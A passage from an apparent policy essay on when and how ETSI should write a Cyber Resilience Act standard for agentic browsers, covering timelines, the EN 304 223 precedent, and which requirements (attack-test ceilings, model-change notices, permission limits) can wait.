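Rules will apply even before there is a standard. Without one, makers of new agentic browsers will depend on the separate judgements of individual assessors from December 2027. This will be hardest for small companies, which can't afford to fail one assessment and prepare for another. Courts will also set standards after the fact when victims sue. People are already using agents that the CRA's design requirements don't yet cover.

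A standard also takes time to write. EN 304 223 took about 19 months, from the start of the UK's consultation in May 2024 to its adoption in December 2025, even though it contains principles rather than detailed tests. If ETSI began a standard for agentic browsers in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, it would finish in August 2028, eight months after the CRA's main duties begin. The Commission would then still have to cite it.

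The reasons for waiting don't apply equally to all five adaptations. There are strong reasons to delay a legal ceiling on attack success rates, because the tests still change from month to month and a number fixed now would probably be wrong. The reasons to delay requiring suppliers to announce new models are much weaker, since that doesn't depend on unsettled research. Permission limits are somewhere in between, because engineers have long known how to make software refuse a request but are still working out which requests a general-purpose agent should never be able to make.

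ETSI could first publish the unsettled parts, such as attack tests for agents, as a technical specification. It did this with EN 304 223, which became a European Standard eight months later. Notified bodies would have a common starting point, manufacturers would know roughly what to expect, and ETSI could correct the tests before anyone gained a presumption of conformity from them.
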